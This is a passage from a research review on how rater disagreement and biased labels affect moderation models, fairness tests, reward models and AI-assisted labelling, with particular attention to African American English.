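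There is some evidence that majority votes represent certain groups of raters better than others. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, examined a set of 14,071 texts that 1,481 people had labelled for positive or negative sentiment. About a third of the raters agreed only weakly with the majority labels. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.42 for white raters and 0.37 for Black raters, and there was no significant difference by gender or politics. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group. (The significance test also implies about 2,390 raters, many more than the dataset has, so the result needs checking.)

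*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". It adds that agreement scores encourage the problem, because a project can raise its score by removing raters who dissent. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that labels are good, but the dissenters may still have been wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an estimate that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Preferences are among the most subjective labels, so error probably explains a larger share when raters apply a detailed rule.

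The two views should agree when a rater misreads a dialect. A rater who mistakes a friendly greeting for a threat has made an error whether the task was to apply a policy or to give an opinion, because the opinion is about something the author did not say. The views conflict when raters understand a post equally well and still judge it differently. A company with a policy has to pick one answer in such cases, but a majority vote may not produce the answer the policy requires.

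### How far guidelines can remove disagreement

Röttger and colleagues tested the difference with 60 online workers in the United Kingdom, randomly divided into three groups of 20. Every worker labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson set as hateful or not. The researchers had picked tweets on which the original three raters split two to one, to make disagreement likely.

| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
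|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A request to apply criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A request to apply criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

When raters labelled tweets, telling them to be objective and giving them a short definition did not measurably reduce disagreement, while detailed guidelines removed most of it. Raters given only the short definition also tended to disagree about the same tweets as raters who gave their opinions, which suggests that they were falling back on their own views. A company that gives its raters one sentence of policy may therefore be collecting their opinions without knowing it.

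The result seems to conflict with the experiment on surgical images, in which longer written instructions did not reduce errors. This may be because raters of hate speech mainly need to know what counts as hate speech, which can be explained in writing. Or the guidelines may have raised agreement without raising accuracy. Twenty people could have agreed on the same misreading, and Röttger and colleagues would not have seen it because they did not compare the answers with expert labels or break them down by dialect.

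### Separating careless raters from groups that differ

A dataset that keeps every dissenting answer also keeps the careless ones. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, present a statistical model that is meant to discard carelessness while preserving differences between groups. It builds on an earlier model called MACE, which assumes, like Dawid–Skene, that each item has one true label. NUTMEG allows one true label for each group of raters. With probability $\theta_j$, rater $j$ gives the label that is true for their group, $G$. Otherwise the rater "spams", answering without regard to the item. The probability that rater $j$ gives item $i$ the label $y$ is

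$$P(Y_{ij}=y) = \theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[T_{iG}=y] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(y)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[T_{iG}=y]$ is 1 if $y$ is the true label for group $G$ and 0 otherwise, and $\xi_j(y)$ is how often the rater picks $y$ when spamming. Somebody has to supply each rater's group, and the model estimates the rest. Given the ten raters in the earlier example, grouped by whether they know the dialect, it should rate all ten as competent and return two different labels for each disputed post.

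The team first tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed about more items, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and MACE became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulated raters matched NUTMEG's assumptions exactly, so this was a favourable test.

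Small groups still needed many labels per item. Five were enough for 92 per cent accuracy on the minority's labels when the minority made up 30 per cent of raters, but more than 15 were needed when it made up 10 per cent. NUTMEG also overestimated how often groups differed when they rarely did, so a company could mistake noise for a difference in outlook.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data from people whose gender, age, race and education they knew. They trained models on the labels, then measured how well the models predicted each group's answers. NUTMEG's labels led to better predictions than the alternatives for politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness. They suggest that opinions in the offensiveness data varied more between individuals than between groups.

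*Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (2023) tested simpler ways of combining labels. Combining each group's labels separately worked well when each item had many labels, and a majority vote that weighted raters by group worked better when each item had few.

None of these methods can distinguish a shared view from a shared mistake. NUTMEG treats whatever a group's attentive members answer as true for that group, so if they all misread a dialect, their mistake would become the group's "true" label. Sap and colleagues found no significant difference by race in how offensive raters found posts in African American English, so grouping raters by a test of dialect knowledge may be more useful than grouping them by demographics.

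### Evidence that could tell error from disagreement

The simplest check is to give raters some of the same items again after a delay. A rater who answers differently the second time was probably careless or unsure. One who gives the same answer may hold a firm view or have a lasting misunderstanding, so repetition reveals only random error. According to a count cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported such a check.

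Asking raters for their reasons reveals more about which labels are errors. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people judge whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and explain each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations without being told whose they were. They stood by 88.6 per cent of their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation, which was true of 129 of the 878 labels. After these were removed, many pairs still had more than one defensible answer. But a rater who has misread a dialect may stand by the mistake, so this test also misses errors that come from ignorance the raters share.

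Chew and colleagues used the same data to ask whether disagreement came mostly from difficult items or from differences between people. If difficult items cause most of the disagreement, a single right answer is plausible. If particular raters consistently accept each other's reasoning and reject other people's, they may be reading the items in different but coherent ways. The researchers concluded that differences between raters explained the disagreement on this task better, although with only four raters the evidence is weak. They also caution that groups of like-minded raters can form because some raters have expertise that others lack, or because they share a bad shortcut.

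Comparing raters with experts can identify the cause of a disagreement, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) did in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. For each of 350 conversations, 123 people judged whether the chatbot's reply was safe, and the researchers worked out simple rules that reproduced each rater's decisions. Some raters marked safe replies as unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful. Whatever their values, they had misunderstood the task, and training could correct this. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts considered those replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them and needed to be clarified.

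For posts in an unfamiliar dialect, a company could ask raters what the author meant before asking whether the post breaks the rule. If raters disagree about the meaning, fluent speakers can say who is right. The company could then explain the meaning to all the raters and collect the labels again. Disagreement that disappears was probably due to missing knowledge, while disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect an unclear rule or a difference in values. Nobody appears to have run this test on a large scale. It would need a comparison group that labels the posts twice without the explanation, because raters change some of their answers anyway when they label a post again.

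## What biased labels do to a model and to its fairness tests

After a company settles on a label for each post, it trains a model to predict those labels. The model therefore learns how likely raters are to say a post breaks the rule, which may differ from how likely the post is to break it.

### How errors shift a model's decisions

Suppose raters' errors depend only on a post's true label and its subgroup, so that $\text{FPR}_g$ and $\text{FNR}_g$ are the same for every post from group $g$. Take a post that, judging by its content, has a probability $p$ of truly breaking the rule. It gets the label "violating" if it breaks the rule and the rater notices, or if it is harmless and the rater makes a mistake. With enough data, a model therefore learns the probability

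$$\tilde p = p\,(1-\text{FNR}_g) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}_g = (1-\text{FPR}_g-\text{FNR}_g)\,p + \text{FPR}_g$$

A typical classifier answers "violating" when $\tilde p$ reaches 0.5. If the two error rates add up to less than 1, this happens when

$$p \ge \frac{0.5-\text{FPR}_g}{1-\text{FPR}_g-\text{FNR}_g}$$

| Raters' false positive rate | Raters' false negative rate | True probability at which the model answers "violating" |
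|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.40 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.60 |

Errors that are equally common in both directions do not move this cut-off. In the third row, the model will flag some posts that have a 60 per cent chance of being harmless.

Only posts with a true probability between 0.40 and 0.50 get a different decision in that row. If nearly all posts are clear-cut, the errors average out and do little harm. Other cut-offs can be affected much more. Suppose the company sends every post with a learned probability of at least 0.2 to raters for review. When both error rates are 5 per cent, the raters get posts with a true probability of about 0.17 or more. When the false positive rate is 20 per cent, the learned probability never falls below 0.2, so every post from that group goes to review.

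Real labelling errors are seldom spread evenly. Raters who mistake reclaimed slurs for attacks make that mistake only on posts containing those slurs. If they wrongly flag 70 per cent of harmless posts that use a slur in a reclaimed way, the model learns to give such posts a 0.7 probability of being attacks and flags them all. More data with the same errors will not correct this.

The formula also assumes that the model can tell which group a post belongs to. This may be possible even if the data leave out group membership, because features such as dialect, names or browsing history, called proxies, can reveal it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of proxies, wrong labels and missing data on seven datasets, five of tabular records and two of medical images. They changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for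 anywhere from none to all of the disadvantaged group's training examples, or removed some or all of the group's examples. They left the test labels unchanged.

Having too few examples from a group contributed less to unfairness than researchers usually assume, while wrong labels combined with proxies could contribute much more. One plausible reason is that a model with few examples from one group can still apply what it has learned from the other, but a model trained on wrong labels learns false patterns. However, the "unbiased" test labels were the datasets' original labels, and some of these, such as records of reoffending, may themselves be biased.

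Biased labels can also make groups easier to distinguish in a network's internal features, as *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* found when it studied models that outline objects in images.

### Why a fairness test can point the wrong way

Many fairness tests compare a model's error rates between groups, using raters' labels as the correct answers. The table shows the results of such a test for a model that makes no mistakes. Each group has 1,000 posts, 10 per cent of which break the rule. Raters miss 5 per cent of violations in both groups, but they wrongly flag 5 per cent of the first group's harmless posts and 20 per cent of the second group's.

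| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts that raters label violating | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless posts that raters label violating | 45 | 180 |
| All posts labelled violating | 140 | 275 |
| – of which the perfect model leaves up | 45 | 180 |
| **Share of violations the model seems to miss** | **32%** | **65%** |

An auditor would conclude that the model is too lenient towards the second group. If the company then made the model stricter with that group, the model would remove harmless posts by the people whom the raters already treat unfairly.

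A model that copied the raters' errors would get a perfect score for both groups, while wrongly removing 5 per cent of the first group's harmless posts and 20 per cent of the second's. (It could copy only errors that follow something visible in the post, such as a slur. No model can predict a rater's random slips.)

To see the general pattern, let $T_g$ be the share of truly violating posts that the model flags, and $F_g$ the share of truly harmless posts that it flags. Let $w_g$ be the share of posts *labelled* violating that really are. If raters' errors are random among posts with the same true label, the share of labelled violations that the model flags is

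$$\tilde T_g = w_g\,T_g + (1-w_g)\,F_g$$

In the table, $w_g$ is 0.68 for the first group and 0.35 for the second. It depends on both prevalence and raters' errors, so a false gap can appear even when raters are equally accurate on both groups. Suppose both error rates are 5 per cent in each group, but 10 per cent of one group's posts break the rule and 30 per cent of the other's do. A perfect model will then seem to miss 32 per cent of violations in the group with fewer violations and 11 per cent in the other.

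Even when the error rates are unknown, researchers can calculate how large they would have to be to overturn a fairness test's result. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The labels came from arrest records, not raters, but they also contain errors, because some people reoffend without being arrested.

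ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for black defendants than for white ones. A popular response was that the gaps reflected different rearrest rates. To test this, Fogliato and colleagues assumed that there were no false arrests and that some white defendants, but no black defendants, had reoffended without being rearrested. They called these assumptions implausible but used them to keep the analysis simple. They also extended the method to cases where both groups have undetected reoffenders. They made no assumption about *which* white defendants had reoffended undetected, so their results are ranges.

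Let $\alpha$ be the share of white defendants who are hidden reoffenders, $n$ the share with no recorded rearrest, and $a$ the share whom the tool rated high-risk but who had no recorded rearrest. The tool's true false positive rate for white defendants then lies between

$$\frac{a-\alpha}{n-\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a}{n-\alpha}$$

The observed false positive rate for white defendants was 23 per cent, and the observed false negative rate was 48 per cent. An $\alpha$ of 12 per cent would make the two races' reoffending rates equal. With that $\alpha$, and if 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested, as in the version of the data that Ceccon and colleagues used, the true false positive rate would be between about 4 and 29 per cent, and the true false negative rate between about 37 and 60 per cent.

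For most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores, the racial gaps were wider than they had appeared. However many hidden reoffenders there were, at least one of the two gaps had to be at least as wide as it had appeared, so equal reoffending rates would not have eliminated the disparities.

The same analysis also weakens the evidence that COMPAS was well calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates whatever their race. A hidden share of 4 per cent could be enough to make the calibration fail, and a share of 7 per cent might do so however the hidden reoffenders were distributed. By contrast, a tool that the team built from Pennsylvania sentencing data seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk, but this problem could disappear if about 7 per cent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

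Such an analysis can show that a conclusion is fragile, but it often cannot establish the truth. If 12 per cent of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the tool's AUC for that group could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

### Why more labels may not help

Extra data only bring a model closer to the learned probability $\tilde p$, so they do not help if $\tilde p$ is wrong. A common response to an unfair model, which is to collect more labels, especially for the group it serves worst, can therefore fail.

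*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* tested this with 1,471 tweets from the Davidson set that 170 online workers had relabelled, about ten workers per tweet. To create a worst case, the researchers kept only one new label for each tweet, from whichever of its raters was most biased against African American English (AAE). They treated the original Davidson labels as correct. Training began with ten labelled tweets, and each of 60 rounds added ten more. The researchers compared five ways of choosing which tweets to label next, three of them designed to make models fairer.

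They reported the clearest results for a common method that picks the tweets the model is least certain about. As more labels came in, the accuracy gap between AAE and other tweets shrank towards zero when measured with the biased labels, but grew when measured with the Davidson labels. The biased labels also made the model look more accurate on AAE tweets than on others, although it was less accurate on them by the Davidson labels. A system that automatically collects extra labels for the worse-served group would therefore have picked the wrong group. Of the five methods, this one looked the fairest by the biased labels but was the least fair by the Davidson labels.

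A simulation with census data on income gave similar results. The experiment with tweets shows what can happen when labels are very biased, but gives little evidence of how often it happens. It also relies on a weak standard of correctness, the Davidson labels, which have themselves been criticised for their treatment of AAE. The researchers acknowledge that these labels may be flawed and think the flaws would lead them to underestimate the problem.

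### When fairness constraints help, and when they do harm

A *fairness constraint* restricts training to models that treat groups alike by some measure. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that such a constraint can sometimes completely remove bias that comes from the training labels, even though developers usually have to calculate the measure from those same labels.

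In their setup, an organisation decides whom to accept for something desirable, such as a job. Applicants belong to group A or group B, and equal shares of each are qualified. Even the best possible model is wrong about a proportion $\eta$ of applicants, because their records do not contain everything relevant. Group A's labels are correct. In group B, raters mark each qualified applicant as unqualified with probability $\nu$, but never make the opposite mistake.

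Suppose $\eta$ is 20 per cent and $\nu$ is 40 per cent. Of the B applicants the best model would accept, 80 per cent are qualified, but only 48 per cent are labelled "qualified". Ordinary training therefore produces a model that rejects everyone in B. The cut-off formula gives the same result, since the cut-off is $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$ and no B applicant's true probability of being qualified is above 0.80.

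Now add a constraint called *equal opportunity*, under which the model must accept the same share of applicants labelled qualified in each group. Because the errors are random, the B applicants who are still labelled qualified are a representative sample of all the qualified ones, so the best model satisfies the constraint. A model that rejects everyone in B would now have to reject everyone in A too, which would make it much less accurate. If $r$ is B's share of all applicants, training with unlimited data recovers the best model whenever

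$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\left[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\right] > 0$$

If B makes up at most a quarter of applicants and the best model is wrong about fewer than a third, this holds for any $\nu$ below 1.

A closely related constraint, *equalised odds*, fails in the same setting. It also requires equal false positive rates, and the best model will seem to have too many false positives in B, because it accepts qualified people whom raters marked as unqualified. (The paper also rejects *demographic parity*, which requires the model to accept equal shares of each group. But its counterexample involves missing applicants. With wrong labels alone, the best model does accept equal shares, so it satisfies that constraint.)

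*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate model of the chosen type is already fair and robust, and that the bias meets certain conditions. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes in stating that constraints on predictions cannot address errors in training labels.

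But constraints can also do serious damage. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, considered two identical groups, one with correct labels and one in which raters make random errors at the same rate in *both* directions. They proved that requiring equal true positive rates on these labels produces a useless model. The formula for $\tilde T_g$ explains why. In the first group, everything labelled positive is positive, so $w_g = 1$. In the second, $w_g$ is less than 1. A model that treats both groups alike can satisfy the constraint only if

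$$T = w\,T + (1-w)\,F$$

and therefore only if $T = F$, which means that it accepts unqualified people as often as qualified ones.

The team tested this on census data by flipping 30 per cent of women's labels and leaving men's alone.

| | Without the constraint | With equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, women | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate, men | 46.8% | 84.3% |
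| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |

Accuracy fell most for men, whose labels the team had not changed.

The two theorems are consistent once $w_g$ is taken into account. In Blum and Stangl's model, raters never label an unqualified person as qualified, so $w_g$ is 1 in both groups and the constraint measures what it is meant to measure. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the class that the constraint relies on includes mislabelled people.

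If content moderation raters' main mistake is to flag a group's harmless posts, some of the posts labelled *violating* will be harmless, while nearly all of those labelled *harmless* will be labelled correctly. A company should then equalise across groups the share of posts labelled harmless that the model leaves up, rather than the share of labelled violations that it catches.

Even the better choice may fail with reclaimed slurs, because the labelling errors are not random. Most posts still labelled harmless would not contain the slur, so a model could treat those posts equally across groups and still remove nearly every reclaimed use.

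Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the true gap between groups when the measured rates are equal. It shows that the gap grows with the difference in raters' error rates, but its exact values are unreliable. The formula assumes that, once the rater's label is known, the true label gives no further information about the model's prediction. A model that predicts from the post itself will usually break this assumption. For the first group in the table with the perfect model, their method would estimate that the model catches 64 per cent of violations, when it actually catches 100 per cent.

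### Correcting for the errors during training

If a company knows its raters' error rates for each group, the simplest correction is to move the model's cut-off. To act on a true probability of 0.5, the cut-off on the learned probability should be

$$\text{FPR}_g + 0.5\,(1-\text{FPR}_g-\text{FNR}_g)$$

For a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false negative rate of 5 per cent, the new cut-off is 0.575. If the company has overestimated the false positive rate, and it is really 5 per cent, this is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.58 on the true probability. The model would then be too lenient towards a group that raters had labelled without bias.

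Wang and colleagues tested two corrections that work during training. The first changes the penalty $\ell$ that a model receives for a wrong prediction. For a post with the label "violating", the new penalty is

$$\tilde\ell(\text{violating}) = \frac{(1-\text{FPR}_g)\,\ell(\text{violating}) - \text{FNR}_g\,\ell(\text{harmless})}{1-\text{FPR}_g-\text{FNR}_g}$$

and the version for "harmless" swaps the two labels and the two error rates. Averaged over raters' errors, this equals the penalty the model would have received with the true label. It requires both error rates for every group.

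The second correction subtracts the penalty the model would get if posts and labels were paired at random, so that the model gets no credit for matching labels by chance. If half of a group's items are positive, the correction needs only the sum of that group's two error rates. Otherwise, it also needs the share of positive items in the group. The team also adjusted the fairness constraints, using the doubtful assumption described above.

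Wang and colleagues added known errors to five datasets and measured the largest gap between groups in true or false positive rates. On the census data, both corrections, when given the true error rates, cut the gap from 8.4 percentage points to 1.5 and 1.2. On a set of 1,000 German credit records, however, the first correction increased the gap from 2.7 to 11.8 points. They attribute this to the small dataset. Its size probably matters because men's error rates of 35 and 55 per cent make the formula's denominator 0.1, which magnifies every chance fluctuation tenfold.

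The team also applied the corrections to the census data without adding any errors, letting the software estimate the error rates. The gap rose from 0.5 points to 3.5 with the first correction and 3.8 with the second, while accuracy fell from 83.8 per cent to 77.0 and 81.2 per cent respectively. The original labels may contain some mistakes, but this is still a reason to avoid correcting for errors that nobody has confirmed.

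Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, avoid the need for error rates by assuming that the true labels meet a chosen standard of fairness, for example that equal shares of each group are positive. They also assume that raters try to be accurate, so the biased labels stay as close to the true ones as their degree of bias allows. Under the equal-shares standard, these assumptions imply that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant for each group. If the constant is 3, an item with a 50 per cent true probability of being positive gets a positive label 75 per cent of the time, while an item with a 1 per cent true probability gets one only about 3 per cent of the time. This is probably more realistic than equal error rates for all items, since it puts most errors on borderline ones.

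Jiang and Nachum proved that giving some training examples more weight can undo this kind of bias without changing any labels. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Train a model and compare the shares of each group that it predicts to be positive.
2. If a group's share is too low, give more weight to its positive examples and less to its negative ones.
3. Retrain the model with the new weights.
4. Repeat until the shares are equal.

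In a test on images of handwritten digits, the researchers changed the labels of a random 20 per cent of the training images to "2". An ordinary model then got 88.2 per cent of test images right, the reweighted model 96.2 per cent, and one trained on the true labels 97.9 per cent. But the researchers had given the procedure the correct share of 2s, 10 per cent. If a company wrongly assumes that two groups break a rule equally often, the procedure will introduce new errors, as would equalising the groups' shares of positives in the combined labels.

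The method produced the smallest unfairness in 15 of 20 comparisons on standard fairness datasets. These datasets have no separate true labels, so the results show that the models met the chosen standard, but not whether they predicted the true labels. On data about crime in American communities, equalising the shares raised the error rate from 11.6 to 30.1 per cent. This could mean that the original labels were very biased or that the correction was wrong, and there is no way to tell which from the data.

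A more recent correction requires only knowing which group has the better labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* addresses cases where raters outline objects too loosely or too tightly for one group, for example when they mark lesions on darker skin. The network learns each group's outlining style, ignoring the suspect group's labels near the edges of objects. It then draws every outline in the style of the group with better labels. This reduced disparities when the researchers had correctly identified that group. If they had chosen the wrong one, the network would presumably have applied the worse style to everyone. An automatic version chooses the group on which the network makes smaller errors early in training, but the researchers warn that this group's images may simply be easier.

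Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, point out that corrections during training don't change the labels themselves. Organisations often use one dataset for many purposes, so anyone who trains or tests another model on it has to deal with the same errors again. Finding the wrong labels and having raters redo them would help every later user.

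## Labels for chatbots, and labels made by AI models

In much of the labelling behind chatbots, a rater reads a user's prompt and two possible answers and picks the better one, whereas moderators and doctors usually label one item at a time. The rater's choice is called a *preference label*. Developers use many of these labels to train a *reward model*, a program that scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen, so a habit that raters share can affect the chatbot's answers to everyone.

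### From choices to scores

As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, explain, developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_0$ depends only on the difference between their scores. If $x$ is the prompt and $r$ the score,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)]}}$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is in African American English (AAE) and the other is in standard English, and raters pick the standard English answer 60 per cent of the time. The reward model will learn to score that answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

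How much this changes the chatbot depends on how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of training:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the chatbot's probabilities of giving an answer before and after training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the push. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before training, it will choose standard English 60 per cent of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 88 per cent when $\beta$ is 5, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong one in the chatbot.

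Real training may not follow the formula so closely. Buyl and colleagues found that reward models could closely reproduce the priorities in raters' choices, but these priorities did not necessarily carry over to the chatbots.

### What "better" means

Preference raters are often told little more than to choose the better answer, or the more helpful or harmless one. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One rater may want the most accurate answer, another may want the chatbot to recommend a doctor, and a third may want it to avoid causing alarm. All three preferences are reasonable, so it is much harder to call a rater's choice an error than it would be under a detailed labelling policy. Prejudice is also harder to spot, because a rater who dislikes a dialect can sincerely report that an answer in it seemed less helpful.

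Some preference labels may not reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of such labels and found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions and did not simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

On some questions, it may matter little who the raters are. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose the preferable of two actions, giving about 23,000 labels. Raters from all the recorded demographic groups chose actions showing a particular trait at similar rates. However, most raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and agreement between groups does not show that they treat everyone's language alike.

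AI companies have published some work on making these judgements more explicit. In August 2025, OpenAI reported comparing the preferences of more than 1,000 people worldwide with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Some disagreements revealed unclear wording, and the company adopted some changes and deferred or rejected others. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, collected the criteria behind people's choices between answers to contested prompts. Scores based on these criteria helped predict rankings that the researchers had not used to build the scores. A company could use such criteria to check whether raters were marking answers down for their dialect.

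But this work is about what people want from chatbots, and no leading laboratory appears to have published error rates by subgroup for its preference raters. Even if one did, its results might not apply to other companies. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers differ strikingly in how they select raters, write instructions, check labels and combine them.

### Reward models and African American English

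*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 popular reward models for bias against AAE. It used 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. Software rewrote the prompts and answers in AAE, using grammar and spelling rules that AAE speakers had checked. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher.

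The team also compared the models' scores for the original and rewritten texts, and for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written in the two dialects. Finally, they tested whether the models scored an AAE answer to an AAE prompt higher or lower than a standard English answer to the same prompt.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Picking the better answer | All 17 models less accurate in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points (average 4); significant for 12 |
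| Scoring software-written AAE | All 17 scored standard English higher |
| Scoring human-written AAE | 6 scored standard English higher, 9 scored AAE higher, 2 showed no significant difference |
| Scoring answers to an AAE prompt | All 17 scored the standard English answer higher |

Some of the mistakes could be harmful. When a prompt in standard English asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one model scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a number, but with the AAE version, it scored the answer with the number higher.

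The third row raises doubts about the second and fourth. AAE speakers rated the spelling software's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so the models may have scored the rewritten texts lower partly because they were awkward. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they were mostly tweets with no prompt, while reward models are trained on answers to prompts.

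Mire and colleagues cannot trace the effect to raters, because they compared finished reward models and did not vary who had labelled the training data. They also did not relabel the AAE versions, so they had to assume that the better answer was still better after the rewriting. Some of the original preferences did not come from raters, because RewardBench sometimes pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's and counts the strong model's as better. They suggest that a shortage of AAE in the training data could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Such a shortage would make reward models worse at AAE even if every rater had been fair.

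The bias could also come from the language model that a developer turns into a reward model. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on the same preference labels, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. Overcoming this difference took roughly 100,000 preference labels or more, and a similar gap involving a third base model, Qwen, remained even with that many labels.

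*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models tested tended to favour standard English continuations of text in AAE. A reward model might therefore be biased against AAE before it learns from any raters.

Newer reward models show a less consistent pattern. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, had ten of them score the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in either AAE or standard English. On average, the models scored the answers higher after standard English problems on algorithm tasks, but higher after AAE problems on logic and planning tasks. All the effects were small.

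This result concerns the dialect of the prompt, so it does not contradict Mire and colleagues. Both formulas above depend only on differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt has no effect. A reward model could therefore score all answers to AAE prompts lower without making the chatbot's answers any worse. The tests in which Mire and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt are more relevant to what a chatbot learns.

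Researchers could isolate the raters' effect by having fluent speakers of African American English and ordinary raters label the same pairs of answers, then training two copies of one base model on the two sets of labels. Any systematic difference between the resulting reward models would come from the labels.

### What changes when an AI model is the rater

Companies increasingly use AI models to label data, including preference data. An AI model does not get tired, and a company can give it a new version of the labelling policy without retraining thousands of people. But if the model misreads a dialect, it may do so in every label it produces.

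Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, provide a formula that makes the trade-off clearer. They consider raters who estimate how a group would judge an item, for example what share of women would find a comment toxic. If $k$ raters each give an estimate and the company averages them, the expected squared error is

$$\mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{(1-\gamma)V}{k}$$

where $\mu$ is the error that the raters have in common, $V$ is how much individual estimates vary, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between the raters' remaining errors. Adding raters reduces only the last term.

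In an invented example, people have a shared error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.1. An AI model has a larger shared error of 0.10 but a variance of only 0.001.

| Who estimates | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One person | 0.043 |
| Ten people | 0.010 |
| One AI model | 0.011 |
| One AI model, for a subgroup where its shared error is 0.30 | 0.091 |

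The model labels most items much more accurately than one person and nearly as accurately as ten. It does worse than one person on the subgroup it misreads, assuming people's errors are the same as before, and running it again will not help.

Some evidence suggests that AI raters are more consistent than people. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three leading models given the same written definitions agreed unanimously more often than three human raters did, in all three categories of harm tested. But different models do not all apply a policy the same way. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of AI raters gave conflicting safety labels to between 10 and 20 per cent of items, even when the models came from the same family. Switching models may therefore change a company's labels even if its policy stays the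 same.

### How well models predict different groups' opinions

Amin and colleagues tested their argument on 120 online comments. At least 50 people from each group of interest had said whether they personally found a comment toxic, and the researchers treated each group's average answer as the correct one. Other people and several AI models then estimated that average for women, men and non-binary people.

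A single estimate of a group's average opinion from an AI model was more accurate than one person's, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's opinions, it was about as accurate as averaging the personal judgements of three to five women. This suggests that a company with one or two raters per item could sometimes represent a group's average opinion better by using a model. But one person's yes or no is bound to be a poor estimate of a group average, so the test favours any rater whose answers vary little. Amin and colleagues expect models to do worse with small or very specific groups, and think that people are still needed for those.

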